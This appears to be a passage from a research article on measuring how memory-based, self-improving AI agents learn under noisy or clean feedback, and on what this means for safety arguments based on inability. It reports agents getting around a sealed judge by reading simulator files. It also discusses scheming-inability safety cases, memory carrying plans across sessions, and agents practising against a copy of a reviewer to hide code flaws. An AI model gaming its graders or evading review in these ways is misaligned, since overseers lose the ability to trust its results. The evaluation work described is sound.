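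*Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) ran this kind of check on SkillPlumber, a method that revises a skill after each failure and counts a task as solved once any attempt passes. With GPT-5.5, five further runs of the unrevised skill each passed between 26 and 35 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks. When the unrevised skill was given as many attempts as the revised ones, SkillPlumber's lead shrank, but it still solved eight or nine more tasks, depending on the model.

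Stored text can also help an agent even when its content is irrelevant to the task. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* tested this on ReasoningBank with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Removing the stored lessons lowered success on all four groups of WebArena tasks. Replacing them with irrelevant advice or strings of symbols made little difference, and sometimes the agent did slightly better. But agents that reread whole past attempts usually did much worse when those attempts were irrelevant.

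A test of noisy feedback can mislead if the agent ignores the content of its lessons. Wrong verdicts then cannot hurt it much, so it will appear to retain nearly all of its gain. Running the agent with irrelevant text in place of its lessons would expose this.

The final test also needs a grader that the agent could not practise against. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* cites RLE-Bench, where coding agents raised their scores on evaluations they could consult but lost 19 to 41 points out of 100 when hidden tests changed the simulated conditions.

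In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built several of these controls into a benchmark of agents that write programs to control robots. They compared one long session with the best of three short ones that took the same total time, ran agents with and without a library of saved skills, and repeated most runs three times. A sealed judge graded the finished programs on starting positions the agents had never seen. Some agents still got around it, for example by reading object shapes from the simulator's files.

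### What to report

A useful report would include:

- the score without memory, the gain under each kind of feedback, and the gain retained
- the judge's leniency and sensitivity, for early and late practice separately
- the share of wrong entries in the store
- the held-out score after each round, using a frozen copy of the store
- the result of every repeated run and every group of tasks, as well as the average
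- the number of attempts, the computing cost and any expert's time

The judge's rates need to be measured more than once because the agent's mistakes change as it learns. Counting wrong entries is simple when the store holds whole attempts, because the answer key can mark them. If the store holds general lessons, people have to read a sample.

A single run for each kind of feedback is not enough. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank three times each with accurate verdicts. In 17 of 24 comparisons, results varied more between runs with memory than without it. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 points with ReasoningBank.

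Task order had a larger effect. In WebArena's default order, which starts with mostly easy tasks, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, it scored 4.5 points below the agent without memory. Repeated runs should therefore use several task orders, and the same ones for every kind of feedback.

### What an average can hide

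*Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to the comparison proposed here. GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated robot and rewrote a page of notes after every attempt. It attempted eight tasks 20 times each, either with or without the official result after each attempt. The table shows its success rates on the four tasks that required the most precision.

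| Task | Without official results | With official results |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 90% | 65% |
| Tightening a nut | 60% | 30% |
| Installing a gear | 25% | 65% |
| Collecting coffee beans | 35% | 50% |
| Average | 52.5% | 52.5% |

With the official results, success rates on individual tasks rose or fell by 15 to 40 points, and these changes roughly cancel out in the average. Perhaps the results helped the agent with gears and misled it about nuts. The differences could also be luck, since each figure comes from one series of attempts, in which an early success could influence all the later notes. Repeating each series would show which explanation is right.

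On the other four tasks, where the objects' positions varied, the official results raised success from 77.5% to 95.0%. In the last five attempts at each of these tasks, the average score, counting partial success, was 71.2 without notes, 90.0 with notes written without official results, and 98.0 with notes written using those results. The agent therefore kept about 70% of the gain from notes when it wrote them without official results. The agent was still learning during these attempts, so the scores do not measure how a frozen store of notes would perform on held-out tasks.

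Identical runs can also produce very different results, as when append-only stores ended either mostly right or mostly wrong. In one of SEAR's conditions, Claude Opus 5 practised without a judge and had to build its own success detector. Three runs scored 4.6%, 15.5% and 23.6%. In the worst run, the agent had calibrated its detector on 16 attempts, and in every failed attempt the object had not moved at all. The detector then reported success on 699 later attempts and was wrong about 91% of them. The agent had saved in memory, as a fact, that the detector was reliable, so every later session relied on it.

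The individual results of those three runs, together with the detector's leniency, would point to a specific fault that a developer could fix. The average alone, 14.6%, looks like mediocre learning.

### How two methods can swap places

Clean feedback may also favour the wrong method. In an invented example, an agent makes 100 practice attempts, 60 right and 40 wrong. Method A stores every attempt that the judge accepts. Method B stores only the accepted attempts that also pass an automatic check. The check passes half of the right attempts and a tenth of the wrong ones, regardless of the judge's verdict.

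Without memory, the agent scores 50% on held-out tasks. Each right entry in the store adds 0.2 points to that score and each wrong one subtracts 0.4. The agent's self-judgement has a leniency of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.9.

| | Store with ground-truth feedback | Score | Store with self-judgement | Score | Gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 60 right, 0 wrong | 62.0% | 54 right, 20 wrong | 52.8% | 23% |
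| Method B | 30 right, 0 wrong | 56.0% | 27 right, 2 wrong | 54.6% | 77% |

With ground-truth feedback, the extra check only throws away good examples, and method A wins by 6 points. With self-judgement, the check removes 18 of the 20 wrong attempts that the judge accepted, and method B wins by 1.8 points.

The methods tie when leniency is 0.375. Asadolahi and colleagues measured the leniency of three models on factual answers and found values on both sides of 0.375, so in this example the better method would depend on the model. A developer can predict such a swap from the judge's leniency, but not from a ranking under clean feedback alone.

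Gain retained can also be misleading without the scores. At a leniency of 0.3, method A would retain only half of its gain and method B would retain 82%, but A would still score higher, at 56.0% against 54.9%.

Yu and colleagues found that noise during learning can reverse the ranking of two methods on RSE-Bench, a benchmark that separates noise during learning from noise during the test. With GPT-5.2, RethinkSkill scored 66.9% after clean learning and ACE scored 64.0%. After learning amid misleading extra material, RethinkSkill fell to 60.4% while ACE stayed at 64.0%. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, RethinkSkill led under both conditions. The noise was clutter in the agent's surroundings, so the experiment does not show how often rankings would change if agents judged their own work.

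### Is clean feedback an upper bound?

In RSE-Bench, noise almost always lowered the final score, and false acceptances let wrong entries into the store. The result with clean feedback may therefore seem to be the most that a deployed agent could learn.

In theory, too, correct verdicts can never leave an ideal learner worse off than noisy ones. The learner could recreate the noisy condition by reversing some correct verdicts at random, and it would do so only if that helped. This argument assumes that the learner makes the best possible use of its feedback and that only the accuracy of the verdicts changes.

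Real agents don't meet the first assumption. ReasoningBank, given accurate verdicts and shuffled tasks, did worse than an agent that stored nothing. On Formula, ACE gained slightly more without labels than with them, and GPT-6 Astra inserted more pegs when it did not see the official results. The last two differences could be chance, but the ReasoningBank loss is harder to dismiss as chance.

The second assumption often fails in deployment because real feedback can contain more information than a benchmark's single bit. In the simulated bank, Mistral Large gained far more from corrections than from an accurate pass/fail bit. An agent whose users explain what they wanted could therefore learn more than a clean one-bit test suggests, even if some of the explanations are wrong. More information also helped Ye and colleagues' agent, which recovered 31% of what it had lost through shuffling when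 the model that writes the lessons was given detailed grading criteria, feedback from the environment and a clearer description of what the agent could do.

Some deployed agents get verdicts as reliable as a benchmark's. A programmer's agent can run the project's tests, and a mathematician's agent can submit a formal proof to a program that checks every step. A user who already knows the answer can also supply a correct verdict. Tests can miss faults, and a proof checker does not verify that the formal statement matches what the user meant. But where the checks are good, the feedback may contain little noise to reduce what the agent gains from learning. A deployed agent may also practise on thousands of similar requests, far more than most benchmarks provide.

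A result obtained with clean feedback is therefore a reasonable upper estimate only for the same agent and method, with the same tasks, amount of practice and level of detail in the feedback. Even then, single runs can exceed it. Someone who wants to know how much an agent could learn at most should test it with the most informative corrections it is likely to receive.

### When a safety argument depends on inability

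That question is most pressing when a developer argues that a system is safe because it cannot do something dangerous. This argument usually relies on tests run before release. If the system keeps learning after release, the developer also has to show that it will still be unable to do it.

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues criticise assessing AI systems at release as if they were frozen, because memory features already in wide use let their behaviour change later. Yao and colleagues' robot shows how large the change can be. On 510 test scenes, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 46.7% of the time without its working notes and 81.7% of the time with notes frozen after at most 15 practice attempts per task with official results. The notes raised its success rate from 11.3% to 82.5% on high-precision tasks, from zero to 90% on collecting coffee beans,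 and from zero to 95% on checking out shopping.

Some of this improvement was narrow. On tasks where the objects stayed in the same place, most movements in a typical successful attempt ended within a centimetre of a position saved in the notes. But the notes also helped on tasks where the layout varied. In a matched test on those tasks, the agent succeeded in 81 of 95 scenes with the notes and 64 without.

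A low starting score is also weak evidence that memory will not help. In SEAR, saved skills added an average of only 3.0 points where a model succeeded less than 30% of the time without them, compared with 12.0 points where it succeeded 30% to 80% of the time. Wang and colleagues explain that the weaker models rarely reused what they had saved. But GPT-6 Astra started near zero on several tasks and still learned them, probably because it was capable enough to work out why its attempts had failed.

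A weak model can also use notes that it could not have written. Yao and colleagues gave Gemini 3.8 Flash the notes that GPT-6 Astra had written on two tasks, and Flash's successes rose from 4 to 25 out of 40. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42.4% on SEAR's hardest tasks with its own library and 60.6% with one written by Claude Opus 5. If an inability argument relies only on tests with the model's own memory store, those tests may underestimate what the model could do with a store copied from another model.

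Developers' safety arguments have been vague about such changes. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals, because it lacked the necessary stealth or awareness of its situation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that the argument does not specify whether it covers only the language model or also long-term memory and tools. The paper recommends that developers justify how long such an argument stays valid and state which observed behaviour would invalidate it.

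Anthropic made a narrower inability argument about Claude Opus 4.6 in its February 2026 risk report. According to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, the company inferred that the risk from automated research was very low because the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. This conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of the tests had become too easy to be informative. Anthropic's risk report also lists constraints on the spread of complex plans among its safeguards. Memory matters for these constraints because a saved note can carry a plan from one session to the next.

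Neither the survey nor the tests of stealth and awareness compared agents that had learned from different kinds of feedback. The experiments that did vary feedback used ordinary tasks such as spreadsheets and peg insertion, so nobody yet knows how much bad feedback would hinder an agent learning a dangerous skill.

A developer could strengthen an inability argument by testing the agent with full memory stores, including one written by a more capable model. The argument could then cover a stated amount of practice, after which the developer would clear the store or repeat the tests. *DelegateEval* (2026) similarly recommends comparing an agent before and after each update on independent tasks, since a larger memory does not by itself make an agent more capable.

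The feedback in these tests should match the feedback the agent would get in the dangerous task. An agent that tries to break into a computer learns at once whether a password works, so a test that makes it judge its own success would underestimate how fast it could improve. An agent that hides a flaw in a program may never learn whether a reviewer noticed it, so a test with always-accurate feedback could overestimate the danger, unless the agent can practice against a copy of the reviewer.
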